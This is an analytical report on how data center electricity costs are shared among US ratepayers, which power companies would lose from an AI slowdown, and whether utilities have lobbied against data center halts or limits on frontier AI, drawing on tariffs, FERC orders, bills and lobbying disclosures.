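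Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) that utilities have a reason to attract data centers with low rates and recover the difference from households and small businesses. Utilities earn a return on what they build for data centers, and those other customers cannot switch to another utility. Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and concluded that commissions often cannot tell whether utilities are doing this.

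One problem Martin and Peskoe identify is the special contract, which a utility negotiates with a single customer. The price and terms are often confidential, so consumer advocates and the public cannot check whether the customer pays the full cost of its service. Commissions review these contracts, but the utility and the customer supply most of the evidence, and both want approval. Martin and Peskoe recommended that states put new data centers on published tariffs and adopt firm guidelines for reviewing special contracts.

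Many states have since taken the first piece of advice, at least in part. But special contracts are still common, and some of the tariffs the industry lists are rules that permit such contracts. The Edison Electric Institute's list includes Alabama, where Alabama Power can require a customer above 30 MW to take a special contract, and Mississippi, where the commission must approve such contracts. The institute notes that these contracts "can" contain minimum bills and the other protections, but they may not.

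Martin and Peskoe also argue that the split between state and federal regulation lets data center costs reach other customers. State commissions set retail rates, but FERC regulates long-distance transmission, whose costs utilities often share across a region. Suppose a region spends $1 billion on lines to reach a cluster of data centers and divides the cost among its utilities according to their shares of peak demand. If the utility that serves the data centers accounts for 20% of the peak, customers of other utilities pay $800 million. The data centers' utility cannot use its tariff to recover any of that $800 million from them.

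Data centers also affect PJM's capacity prices, which no single utility's tariff controls. Some utilities do make data centers pay for their own supply. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia buys power for its data centers at market prices under separate agreements, and Florida Power & Light bills data centers for the new plants they make necessary. These arrangements don't lower anyone else's capacity price. Bertolacini and colleagues' test of GS-5 left out the effect of capacity prices on other customers.

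The utilities answer that large customers pay the full cost of their service under the new tariffs and leave other customers better off. The Edison Electric Institute lists many estimates of the savings. Duke expects each 1,000 MW data center to save its existing customers almost $1 billion over a 15-year contract, and AES Indiana expects a Google project to save its existing customers $770 million.

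Projections by companies that want the projects approved are weak evidence, especially when the benefits arrive years later, and actual rate decisions are better. Alliant has frozen its base rates in Iowa for five years and attributes this partly to data center growth. AEP Ohio has filed a settlement that would cut an average household's distribution charges by about $1.22 a month. These cases show that data centers can help pay for the existing grid, but they do not resolve Martin and Peskoe's complaint about regional costs, because a utility can lower its own rates while its neighbors pay more for transmission and capacity.

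### The pledge and the House bill

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at a meeting with President Trump, according to Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill* (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and to pay for all the delivery upgrades they require. By September more than 300 companies and organizations, including utilities and cooperatives, had signed.

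The pledge is voluntary, but it is broader than most tariffs because it covers new generation as well as wires. The six reactor contracts described earlier would not satisfy it by themselves, since only 19% of their capacity is new, though the buyers may be adding supply elsewhere. A promise to pay for upgrades also gives a utility less protection than collateral it can draw on if the company cancels.

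The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would have put part of the pledge into law. Its proposed standard would require customers with loads of 100 MW or more at one site to pay for the plants and lines they need, and to give the utility financial assurance before it starts upgrades. But no state would have to adopt the standard. State commissions would have to start considering it within one year and decide within two, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

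The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. The next day Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote. Husted argued that if Americans thought every data center would raise their bills, communities would reject projects and construction would slow. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected that the standards were optional and offered a bill that would force large customers to pay. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, blocked Heinrich's bill.

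The Senate voted 57 to 43 for the House bill on September 30, three votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. All 43 opponents were Democrats or independents, according to *Senate Democrats Block Ratepayer Protection Act Aimed at Shielding Families* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

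Heinrich's objection is fair, because a state could meet the bill's requirements by holding a proceeding and adopting nothing. Still, 25 states already have a tariff, and the bill might have prompted the others to consider one. Heinrich's alternative would have gone further, but the Senate has never voted on it.

### FERC's large-load rules

State tariffs cannot settle how a region shares its costs, so that question falls largely to FERC. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked the commission to write national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate grid. The proposal was mainly meant to connect these loads faster, though its goals also included affordable and reliable service, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026).

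FERC dealt first with data centers beside power plants in PJM. In December 2025 it found PJM's rules for them unjust and unreasonable and ordered three new kinds of transmission service, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. One lets a customer contract for a fixed amount of grid power. For example, a 1,000 MW data center beside an 800 MW plant could contract for 200 MW and pay for transmission based on that amount. If the plant broke down, the data center would have to cut its use to 200 MW. The other two services are not firm, so the grid operator can withhold power when supplies are short, and one of them lasts only until the necessary upgrades are complete.

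This arrangement can spare other customers the cost of lines for the full 1,000 MW, but only if the data center cuts back. It also leaves the region without the 800 MW that an existing plant used to supply. FERC requires every such data center to pay for some of the services that keep the grid stable, even when it draws no power from the grid.

On June 18, 2026, FERC largely upheld the PJM order. It also told the six regional grid operators it regulates to show that their rules deal adequately with large loads or to propose changes (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC's action stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland,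 *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026). The June orders do not apply to most of the Southeast, which has no regional grid operator and where Southern and Duke are planning some of the country's largest building programs.

PJM tried to protect other customers with a plan to cut power first to new data centers that don't bring their own capacity. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). A data center in PJM can therefore still add to the region's demand without adding to its supply, unless its state or utility requires otherwise.

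## Which power companies would lose from an AI slowdown?

Which power companies would lose depends on what slows AI. Lawmakers could limit the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems), states could halt new data centers, or customers could buy less computing. Each would reduce electricity demand by a different amount and on a different schedule, and a power company that loses from one may gain from another.

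### How much demand would disappear, and when

AI companies use electricity to train new models and to run finished ones for users (inference). A legal limit on frontier AI would mainly cancel planned training campuses. Assuming, as a rough guess, that these campuses make up a quarter of the 90 GW of data center growth that utilities forecast by 2030, the limit would remove about 22 GW of that growth, most of it probably from 2028 on.

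The limit on training would also change where the demand is. Good (2026) explained in an S&P Global article on utility stocks that training needs large clusters of machines working in step, while inference can run at smaller sites near users. Nick Amicucci of the investment bank Evercore expects inference sites of 50 to 400 MW. Utilities building for giant campuses would therefore lose most. Companies that own wires near large cities, such as Exelon and Consolidated Edison, might lose nothing.

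A halt on new data centers could block only new approvals, or it could also stop sites under construction, which would affect far more capacity. *The election's data center glitch* (Dabbs) cites an estimate that 86 GW is already under construction across the country. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the research firm Rystad Energy expects developers to add 121 GW from 2027 through 2030, of which only 16%, about 19 GW, still needs approval. A permanent halt on approvals would therefore have little effect on power companies before 2028, but it would remove up to 19 GW by 2030 and nearly all growth after that.

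A fall in demand for computing would reduce power use even at data centers that are already running. If it stopped half of the forecast growth and cut a fifth of the roughly 28 GW that existing data centers draw at their peak, demand on the grid would be about 51 GW lower than forecast. A fall could also come faster than a law, since developers can stop ordering new sites within a few months. Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*, estimates that a developer has spent less than $1 million per MW before construction starts. A finished site with chips but no power costs its owner $8.4 million to $14.7 million per MW each year. In a slump, developers would therefore cancel early-stage projects first, and owners of finished sites would try hard to keep them in use.

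The likelihood of such a fall is disputed. Wang and Chen (2026) concluded in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in particular places, including speculative data center projects. They found that the largest infrastructure companies had revenue to support much of their value. If they are right, a partial fall that starts with speculative developers is more likely than a collapse.

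### Five groups that bear the risk

The ratings in this table are judgments, not measurements.

| Who bears the risk | Legal limit on frontier AI | Halt on new data centers | Fall in demand for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated utilities | Small: less growth near training campuses | Medium: less growth after about 2028 | Large: less growth and perhaps refused costs |
| Merchant generators | Small: slightly lower prices | Mixed: fewer new deals, less competition for existing ones | Large: lower market prices at once, lower profits later |
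| Reactor restart owners | Very small | Very small | Medium: buyers may try to leave |
| Cooperatives and ratepayers | Small, except near a canceled campus | Mixed: lower market prices, fewer customers to share costs | Large where tariffs are weak |
| Federal government as lender | Very small | Very small | Small |

A regulated utility can usually keep charging customers for the plants its commission has approved, so a slowdown mainly reduces its future growth. For example, a utility with a $20 billion rate base, half of it financed by shareholders who earn 10%, makes a yearly profit of $1 billion. If the rate base grows by 9% a year, the profit reaches $1.54 billion in five years. If a halt on data centers cuts that growth to 5%, the profit reaches only $1.28 billion. Profit still grows, but in the fifth year it is 17% lower than expected by shareholders who paid for the faster growth.

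A legal limit on frontier AI would have the same effect on a smaller scale, mostly on utilities with very large training sites. A fall in demand is worse because it can leave finished plants without a customer, and the commission may refuse to let the utility recover their cost. An essay in Heatmap on the financing of the AI boom warned that a sudden change in investors' mood could strand both data centers and the energy projects built for them.

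**Merchant generators.** The market price of a merchant's output can fall as soon as traders expect less demand, but profits fall later because large merchants hedge, selling most of their output in advance at fixed prices. By the end of October 2026, Vistra (2026) had hedged about 100% of its expected output for 2026, 98% for 2027 and 78% for 2028. For a plant that generates 7 million MWh a year, a $10 per MWh fall in price would cost $70 million a year with no hedging. At Vistra's hedging levels, it would cost about $1.4 million in 2027 and $15 million in 2028. PJM's auctions have also fixed capacity prices until at least May 2028.

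A halt on new data centers would mean fewer new contracts for merchants, but it would make customers that already have approval more valuable. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect tougher approval rules to give approved projects "a significant advantage", according to Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep*. A merchant with a plant beside such a project could ask a higher price for its power.

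Utility construction is also a risk for merchants. At a December 2026 conference, one merchant chief executive complained that utilities show little interest in buying merchants' power at "a small fraction of new-build costs" because they "don't earn a return" on it (Howland, 2026, *IPPs see power supply hedging, load management as keys to affordability*). If the data centers don't come, the plants that utilities built will push down the market price, and merchants will lose revenue while the utilities may still recover their costs.

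**Reactor restart owners.** Crane and Duane Arnold would probably still earn their contract prices under a legal limit or a halt on new data centers, though a slump would tempt the buyers to renegotiate. The owners' parent companies would lose more on their other plants, many of which sell at market prices. Palisades depends least on AI of the three because it sells to cooperatives.

Ratepayers are at risk when a utility builds equipment for a customer that then cancels or leaves. A legal limit would expose them to this in a few places, such as a county with a half-built plant for a canceled training campus. A halt announced early enough would prevent it, because the utility would not have started building. An early halt would also ease capacity prices in PJM, but fewer new customers would share the cost of the existing grid. A general slump would be the worst case, particularly for a cooperative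 that sells nearly all of its power to data centers. Market power would be cheaper, but ratepayers would have to pay part of the cost of surplus plants.

**The federal government as lender.** The Energy Department loses money on its reactor loans only if a borrower fails to repay. Vistra expects adjusted profit before interest, taxes and depreciation of $7.7 billion to $8.5 billion in 2027, about twice the $4.2 billion the department has offered to lend it. A limit on frontier AI or a halt on data centers would hardly change its ability to repay. A long slump might, but the loans would still be backed by working reactors.

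### Planned data centers at risk after the 2026 elections

After the November 2026 elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faces new risk, concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). All three states elected Democratic governors who had campaigned for a pause on data centers or for tighter rules.

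Other firms produced very different numbers. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* added up the planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. The Reuters factbox gave estimates by Goldman Sachs and UBS. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*, by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, reported a GLJ Research estimate for Texas alone.

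| Estimate by | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Orennia | Planned capacity that faces new risk | 191 GW |
| Cleanview | Planned capacity in nine states whose leaders back a pause | 158.6 GW, or 41% of US plans |
| Goldman Sachs | Planned capacity in states where Democrats could restrict data centers | about 45% of US plans |
| UBS | Capacity expected to open in 2028 that pauses could affect | about 30% |
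| GLJ Research | Texas capacity exposed at once | about 13 GW |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity that pauses would delay | about 3 GW, or over 10 GW if they last another year |

The large numbers mostly count everything developers have announced in a state, including many projects that would never have opened. Rystad Energy expects only 121 GW, or 40%, of the 300 GW announced for 2027 through 2030 to open. If the same share of Orennia's 191 GW opens, the total is about 77 GW. If 16% of that still needs approval, a governor's decision could affect about 12 GW, close to Rystad Energy's figure for a long pause. The national percentages may not hold in Texas, where more projects are at an early stage. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites a count of 25 GW under construction there, 4.6 GW permitted and 90 GW that developers had only announced or submitted for grid studies.

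Rystad Energy also found that slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. These delays reduce utilities' near-term sales more than the pauses do.

### What investors did

Before the elections, investors had begun to separate utilities by how much they depended on data centers. Entergy's share price rose nearly 150% from the start of 2024 to July 2026, and analysts at the bank Mizuho wrote that expected growth in earnings per share "is now king". Amicucci told Good that utilities need firm contracts if investors are to keep treating their shares like safe bonds. Andrew DeVries of the research firm CreditSights doubted that a company could grow faster without becoming riskier. The bank Jefferies reported a sharp rise in investors looking for utilities less dependent on data centers, and named Xcel as a good example. By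 early June, an index of US utility shares had fallen 5% from its February peak while the broader market had gained 9%, according to Morningstar's *US Utilities Outlook* (2026).

After the elections, merchants' shares fell hardest. Texas-based Vistra lost 19% within days, Zeitlin reported. J.P. Morgan said NRG, Constellation and Talen could also come under pressure. Morgan Stanley expected investors to move into more defensive utilities, such as Ameren, Consolidated Edison and Duke. Duke has the largest capital plan in the country. If investors still use its shares as a refuge from a data center slowdown, they probably expect its regulators to let it recover most of what it spends.

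Only part of Vistra's fall can be due to Texas politics, since the whole stock market fell after the elections. But three days after the vote, the company raised the midpoint of its 2026 profit forecast. Its shares closed at $112.89 on November 5, according to RTTNews' *Vistra Q3 Profit, Revenue Rise; Raises Outlook; Announces $1.5 Bln Share Buyback* (2026), and traded at about $129 on December 4, according to MarketBeat's *Vistra (NYSE:VST) Stock Falls 3.5% Following Analyst Downgrade*. By then they had regained somewhat more than half of the loss.

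Merchant power companies' shares also react to doubts about demand. Constellation fell by more than 3.5% on November 17, a day with no new state restrictions, as traders waited for Nvidia's earnings report and the stock market debut of the AI company Anthropic, according to Dow Jones' *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026).

### From stakes to a lobby

Does having money at stake turn power companies into a lobby against slowing AI? Three theories bear on this.

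The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. Everyone in a group benefits from its lobbying, including members who did not pay, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if

V > C

where V is that member's own gain and C is the cost of the campaign. Suppose a law would cost 20 power companies $50 million each, and a campaign to defeat it costs $10 million. Any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. If the same law would save 100 million households $10 each, the total is also $1 billion, but no household would spend $10 million to get $10.

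The power industry fits this description fairly well. It has a few dozen large companies, and its utilities already have a trade association, so they don't have to organize from nothing. But Olson's argument assumes that members want the same thing, and the table of exposures shows that they often don't. Vistra's executives supported the pause that Texas began in August 2026 (DiGangi 2026, *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say*). Chief executive Jim Burke wanted the connection queues "culled". A merchant generator with working plants and signed customers may benefit when speculative developers drop out.

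Olson's logic also gives power companies a reason to stay out of a fight over frontier AI. AI developers and technology companies would lose far more from a legal limit, so a utility can expect them to pay for the campaign. Households sometimes live close together and have a lot at stake too. People near a proposed data center face noise, construction and higher bills, and Nieboer counted 44 of 45 local votes in favor of limits in November 2026. Small groups probably have the greatest advantage in rate cases, which few customers follow.

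In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh, who studies energy policy, argued that fossil fuel technologies, the companies that own them and the government bodies that regulate them grew up together, and that each now makes the others harder to change. He called this carbon lock-in, and electricity was one of his main examples. Regulators let utilities earn a return on new plants, larger plants made power cheaper, customers used more of it, and the extra use justified more plants.

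Data centers have restarted part of this cycle. A forecast of new demand justifies a plant, the plant earns a return, and the utility then looks for customers to keep the plant busy. The new version doesn't make power cheaper, since recent plants often cost more than old ones. More importantly, most of the equipment isn't specific to AI. A gas plant can serve a factory or a suburb, so its owner is locked into selling electricity, but not to data centers. Lock-in to AI is strongest for a substation that serves one campus, or for a plant far larger than its area needs. It is still weak for much of the $1.4 trillion in capital plans because utilities haven't spent the money yet, but it will grow as they spend it.

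Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Each side fights to protect the value of what it owns, and the fight becomes "existential" when some owners could lose everything. Green's later book counts electric utilities among the companies trying to slow the move away from fossil fuels, according to a University of Toronto summary, *Existential Politics*.

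The theory roughly carries over to AI. AI has made some owners' plants, wires and shares worth more, while other people pay higher bills or lose farmland and quiet because of it. But few power company assets would become worthless in an AI slowdown, as a coal plant might under a ban on coal. If a reactor's output sold for $80 per MWh under contract and $64 on the market, losing the contract would cut its revenue by a fifth, but it could still sell power. The companies with an existential stake are developers whose only business is data centers, and perhaps a generating company that has built a plant for a single campus. The theory therefore suggests that regulated utilities will object to a slowdown but fight it less hard than they fought climate policy. A large fall in demand would give them more at stake, but lobbying could not restore customers' demand for computing.

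### When households need the data centers' payments

An AI slowdown can also hurt a utility's other customers, because their bills rise if the utility loses data center payments it had budgeted toward shared costs.

Suppose a data center pays a utility $140 million a year, with $100 million covering a plant built for it and $40 million going toward shared costs such as existing lines. Other customers buy 20 million MWh a year. If the data center closes, nobody else buys the plant's output, and no exit fee applies, those customers must cover the whole $140 million. That adds $7 per MWh, or about $5.80 a month for an average household. The commission that approved the plant would also have to approve the increase. Both the commission and the households therefore have a reason to want the data center to stay in business, whatever they thought of the original proposal.

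With an exit fee that covers the plant's undepreciated cost, customers lose only the $40 million discount, or about $1.70 a month per household. A strong tariff therefore removes most of the need, and losing a discount is easier to accept than a bill for an unused plant. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states have proposed a similar protection for new power plants. Under their plan, data centers would provide the revenue for $15 billion of new supply "whether they show up and use the power or not", according to Heatmap's *How Trump Made an Electricity Price Deal With Democrats*.

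This dependence gives households a reason to fear the closure of existing data centers, but much less reason to oppose a halt on new ones, which would leave current payments in place. For example, voters in Georgia, where Southern owns the main utility, elected a governor who wants to pause all new data center construction, Cleanview reported, and gave Democrats a majority on the commission that sets Georgia Power's terms. A limit on frontier AI would fall between these cases, since it could close some existing training sites.

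### Would other buyers take the power?

If electricity is scarce, power companies may lose little from an AI slowdown, because other customers will buy what the canceled data centers would have used. The PJM region best supports this argument. In two recent capacity auctions, PJM failed to secure enough supply to meet its reliability standard of no more than one shortage in ten years. A report for Pennsylvania's utility commission found that by 2030 there could be six such shortages, according to WHYY's *Data center growth could mean blackouts in coming years*. In the report's worst case, blackouts would occur on 13 days a year.

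In a region that is 5 GW short of supply, a law that canceled 3 GW of training sites would still leave it 2 GW short. Capacity prices would stay high, and merchant generators would lose almost nothing. Utilities would have other customers for their new plants, and might prefer them, since factories and homes are less likely to all leave at once. This argument holds for a limit on frontier AI and for a short halt on new data centers.

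This argument fails if demand falls a lot. The same Pennsylvania report expects the region's electricity use to nearly double between 2025 and 2040, almost entirely because of data centers, so canceling them would remove the cause of the scarcity. If a slump removed 8 GW of demand from the example region, the 5 GW shortage would become a 3 GW surplus, and the price would fall for every plant.

To replace lost AI demand, a power company also needs other buyers it can reach. A merchant generator in Pennsylvania can sell throughout the PJM market, but Entergy could sell surplus power from its gas plants for Meta in rural Louisiana only as far as the region's power lines can carry it.

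## Have power companies lobbied against slowing AI?

Power companies lobbied heavily on data centers in 2026. Most of the lobbying they disclosed concerned the cost of power plants and power lines, which a utility can care a great deal about without caring how fast AI develops.

### What would count as evidence

Lobbying over costs is the weakest evidence that power companies oppose slowing AI, because a utility may want data centers to pay for their own connections whether the industry is growing or shrinking. Lobbying against a halt on new data centers is stronger evidence, since the company would be trying to avoid losing future customers. Lobbying against legal limits on AI development would be the strongest. Those limits would affect a power company mainly by reducing electricity demand, so a utility that spent money fighting them would probably be protecting that demand.

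Lobbying over costs can still help AI companies indirectly, if Senator Husted was right that communities reject data centers when they expect higher bills.

Federal lobbying records often don't separate these motives. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, organizations that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their total lobbying spending every quarter and list the issues they worked on, with bill numbers where practicable. They don't have to divide the spending among the issues or state which side they took. The reports also leave out lobbying of state legislatures, where many proposals to halt data centers begin.

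### The surge in lobbying on data centers

A POLITICO review found that more than 200 companies, trade associations and advocacy groups lobbied the federal government on data centers from April to June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier (Cama, *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, 2026). Electric utilities were among the most active. Elizabeth Whitney, who lobbies for cooperatives and city-owned utilities, said almost all of her clients were working on the subject.

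Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) spent $3.5 million on federal lobbying that quarter and Southern spent $3.2 million, the most in the energy sector. The leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million. The largest power companies could therefore add a lot to a campaign against limits on AI if they chose to join one.

But these totals cover every subject, so they can be misleading. For example, PG&E's federal lobbying that quarter centered on a bill about grid security and another about infrastructure, according to Legis1 (2026), a service that summarizes congressional records.

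PG&E also spent $2.86 million lobbying California's state government in the same three months, its second-highest quarter since 1999. *The data center backlash is here* (2026), a CalMatters investigation republished by KPBS, ranked PG&E first in spending among the companies trying to stop or weaken seven data center bills. PG&E told CalMatters that less than 5% of the money, or under $143,000, went to data center issues. Nobody outside the company can check that figure, because California doesn't require a breakdown by bill either.

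Even $143,000 would be more than double the roughly $60,000 that the Data Center Coalition had spent in California by late August. The coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed nearly every bill that would regulate data centers. However, Matthew Freedman of The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, said the strongest opponents were the groups representing data centers and technology companies. He thought utilities also had a strong motive to influence the bills, since data centers give them a reason to expand the grid. Several of the seven bills would have moved costs from ordinary customers to data centers, and none would have halted construction.

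Utilities were on track to spend $150 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $132 million in 2024 and the most since 2010, according to OpenSecrets data in Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025). Data centers were only one reason for the increase, because Congress also cut back clean energy tax credits that year. The Edison Electric Institute spent $2.56 million in the first quarter of 2026 lobbying on subjects that included tax, cybersecurity and grid modernization, Legis1 (2026) reported.

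Companies that sell equipment to the power industry lobby too. In late 2025, Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity from natural gas, told Congress and the White House about problems in delivering enough power to data centers, according to Spotlight PA (2026). It spent $330,000 on federal lobbying that quarter. In January, AEP renewed an agreement to buy Bloom's fuel cells, raising the deal's total value to $2.65 billion. A supplier like Bloom could lose new orders soon after a halt on data centers, while a utility would keep collecting revenue from the plants it already owns.

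### The fight over H.R. 9340

Much of this attention went to H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would ask states to consider making large customers pay for the plants and wires they need. Cama counted about three dozen companies that lobbied on it. Shimel (2026), in *Follow the Lobby Money*, searched the disclosures for the bill's number and title and found 50 organizations and 206 named lobbyists. The organizations spent about $42.4 million on federal lobbying that quarter, but Shimel warns that this total covers all their issues and may count some payments twice.

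| Type of organization | Number | Known positions |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities, grid operators and electricity associations | 22 | The Edison Electric Institute welcomed the White House pledge on which the bill was based |
| Industrial and manufacturing interests | 14 | Steelmakers and other large power users opposed the first version; steelmakers welcomed the narrower one |
| Data center companies and technology trade groups | 8 | The Data Center Coalition, Google and Microsoft endorsed the first version; the coalition opposed the narrower one |
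| Energy suppliers, equipment makers, labor and others | 6 | None reported |

The sharpest conflict was between data centers and factories. The first version of the bill, introduced on June 18, covered any new nonresidential customer of 100 MW or more. Five days later, a group of industrial power users asked the committee to limit the bill to computing facilities and supplied replacement wording. Data center companies endorsed the broad version, and their coalition's president promised that they would pay the full cost of their energy. Within another week, lawmakers had drafted an amendment that mostly followed the industrial users' request. The coalition then opposed the bill, arguing that the change singled out data centers and left households exposed to the costs of other large customers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing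 Energy Demands* (2026).

Utilities had less to fear from either version, since both would help them recover the cost of what they built. Whitney said that utilities want an orderly system that protects their customers and still lets utilities serve data centers. The Edison Electric Institute has taken a similar position. In *America's Electric Companies Partner to Protect Local Families & Small Businesses* (2026), it welcomed the pledge that technology companies signed in March. The White House extended the pledge in July to 187 utilities, cooperatives and data center developers, according to POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*. The institute's president, Drew Maloney, also praised the industry's work to "protect customers and power innovation" in *America's Electric Companies Are Protecting Customers and Powering Innovation* (2026).

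These statements support connecting data centers, as expected from an association whose members earn a return on the connections. The association didn't say in them what its members would do if a government stopped the construction. The bill also posed little threat to anyone's plans. Howland reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) that ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making through their own tariffs. So the disclosures, which list 22 power organizations, are weak evidence of an effort to protect AI from being slowed.

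### Lobbying against halts on data centers

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national halt to the construction of new data centers. Under the Senate bill, S. 4214, the halt would last until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A power company that opposed the bill would be opposing a deliberate attempt to slow AI, even if its concern was electricity sales.

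The Data Center Coalition publicly opposed the bill, warning of lost jobs, lost tax revenue and slower online services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Cama lists a national moratorium among the subjects organizations lobbied on from April to June, and writes that the lobbying was "at least keeping national moratorium demands at bay". Lobbying may have helped hold off a moratorium, but the bill had little chance to begin with. Most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea when it was introduced, and some argued that a halt would give China the lead in AI.

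State halts matter more to power companies because several states have adopted them. Opposing one is risky for a regulated utility because the state that imposes the halt also sets the utility's rates. Merchant generators don't face this risk because they have no rate cases. Yet Vistra supported the Texas pause, so companies that sell power to data centers won't necessarily oppose a halt.

### The American Infrastructure Alliance

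The most organized campaign against state halts comes from the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, its data center company QTS, the Japanese investor SoftBank and building trades unions. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reported its launch on September 28, 2026, five weeks before the elections. The American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) calls itself the first national coalition of labor and business on data centers. In the trade press, Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, described its first job as stopping states from blocking data centers.

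The alliance has 20 member organizations and a budget in the millions of dollars. It started in Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Texas. It asks states and towns to require large users to pay their own electricity costs, new data centers to meet clear environmental standards, and developers to make enforceable promises on water use and community benefits. In return, it wants local governments to drop their moratoriums, according to Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails for Indiana data centers* (2026).

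A poll in Indiana suggests why the alliance chose this approach. 19% of residents supported new data centers, and nearly three-quarters opposed them. When the pollsters described the proposed conditions, support rose to 44%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the alliance paid for the survey and respondents may assume that such promises will be kept. Still, the result fits the idea that settling the question of cost can weaken demands for a halt.

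The alliance's influence is harder to show. Indiana Public Media saw signs of it in Kokomo, where Digital Realty, a data center company and alliance member, has proposed a 476-acre campus. The city's mayor, Tyler Moore, endorsed similar conditions and criticized moratoriums. But Moore published those conditions in August, before the alliance's launch, and he had reasons of his own, including the $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax that the campus could bring in.

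Indiana Public Media described the alliance's members as AI companies, labor unions and investors. It named no utility, but it did not list all 20 members, so a power company could be among them. Blackstone connects the alliance to the power industry through its investments. One of its funds has owned 19.9% of NIPSCO, the main electric utility in northern Indiana, since the end of 2023, and another Blackstone business agreed in 2025 to buy TXNM Energy, which owns utilities in New Mexico and Texas. Blackstone could therefore profit from both the data centers and the power lines that serve them.

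The unions have a more direct reason to join. PBS reported that their national leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen, and that technology companies are spending millions of dollars on training programs. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which represents utility employees as well as construction workers, also lobbied on the California bills. An official of its Kokomo local praised the mayor's approach.

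Utilities benefit from such a campaign whether or not they join it, so they can let others pay for it, as Olson's theory predicts. If the alliance keeps Ohio or Georgia open to data centers, AEP and Southern will sell them power without having to argue publicly with a governor.

### Limits on AI development

Evidence that power companies have lobbied against limits on AI itself would have to show a company lobbying on bills that regulate how developers build or release advanced systems. Three such proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, were before Congress in December 2026.

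Two power companies' federal lobbying reports for April to June 2026 help show what utilities mean when they disclose lobbying on AI. One is a *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed by John Hudson, the company's head of external affairs. It lists "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence" in its energy section, between permitting reform and data centers. That section also lists H.R. 9340, uranium imports and insurance against cost overruns on new reactors. The technology section covers radio spectrum and the service that locates buried utility lines before people dig. The company's interest in AI was therefore probably about electricity demand.

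Kenneth Lynch signed the second *Lobbying Report* (2026), which lists "Artificial intelligence issues generally", also in the energy section. The wording seems to be standard. Another *Lobbying Report* (2026), which an outside lobbying firm filed for a client, uses the same words and lists most of the same bills, with the same misplaced period in "HR. 3628". Someone presumably copied one list from the other, or both from a shared template.

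None of the three reports lists S. 4214 or any of the three frontier AI proposals, although they list dozens of other bills by number. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that these organizations did not treat limits on AI as a priority. The phrase "issues generally" could cover almost any topic, and the reports stop at June 30, so they can't show any lobbying later in the year. Three reports are also a small sample, since 22 power organizations worked on H.R. 9340 alone. A public statement against one of the frontier bills from the Edison Electric Institute, the Nuclear Energy Institute or a large builder such as Entergy or NextEra would be much stronger evidence of opposition than a disclosure that contains the words "artificial intelligence".

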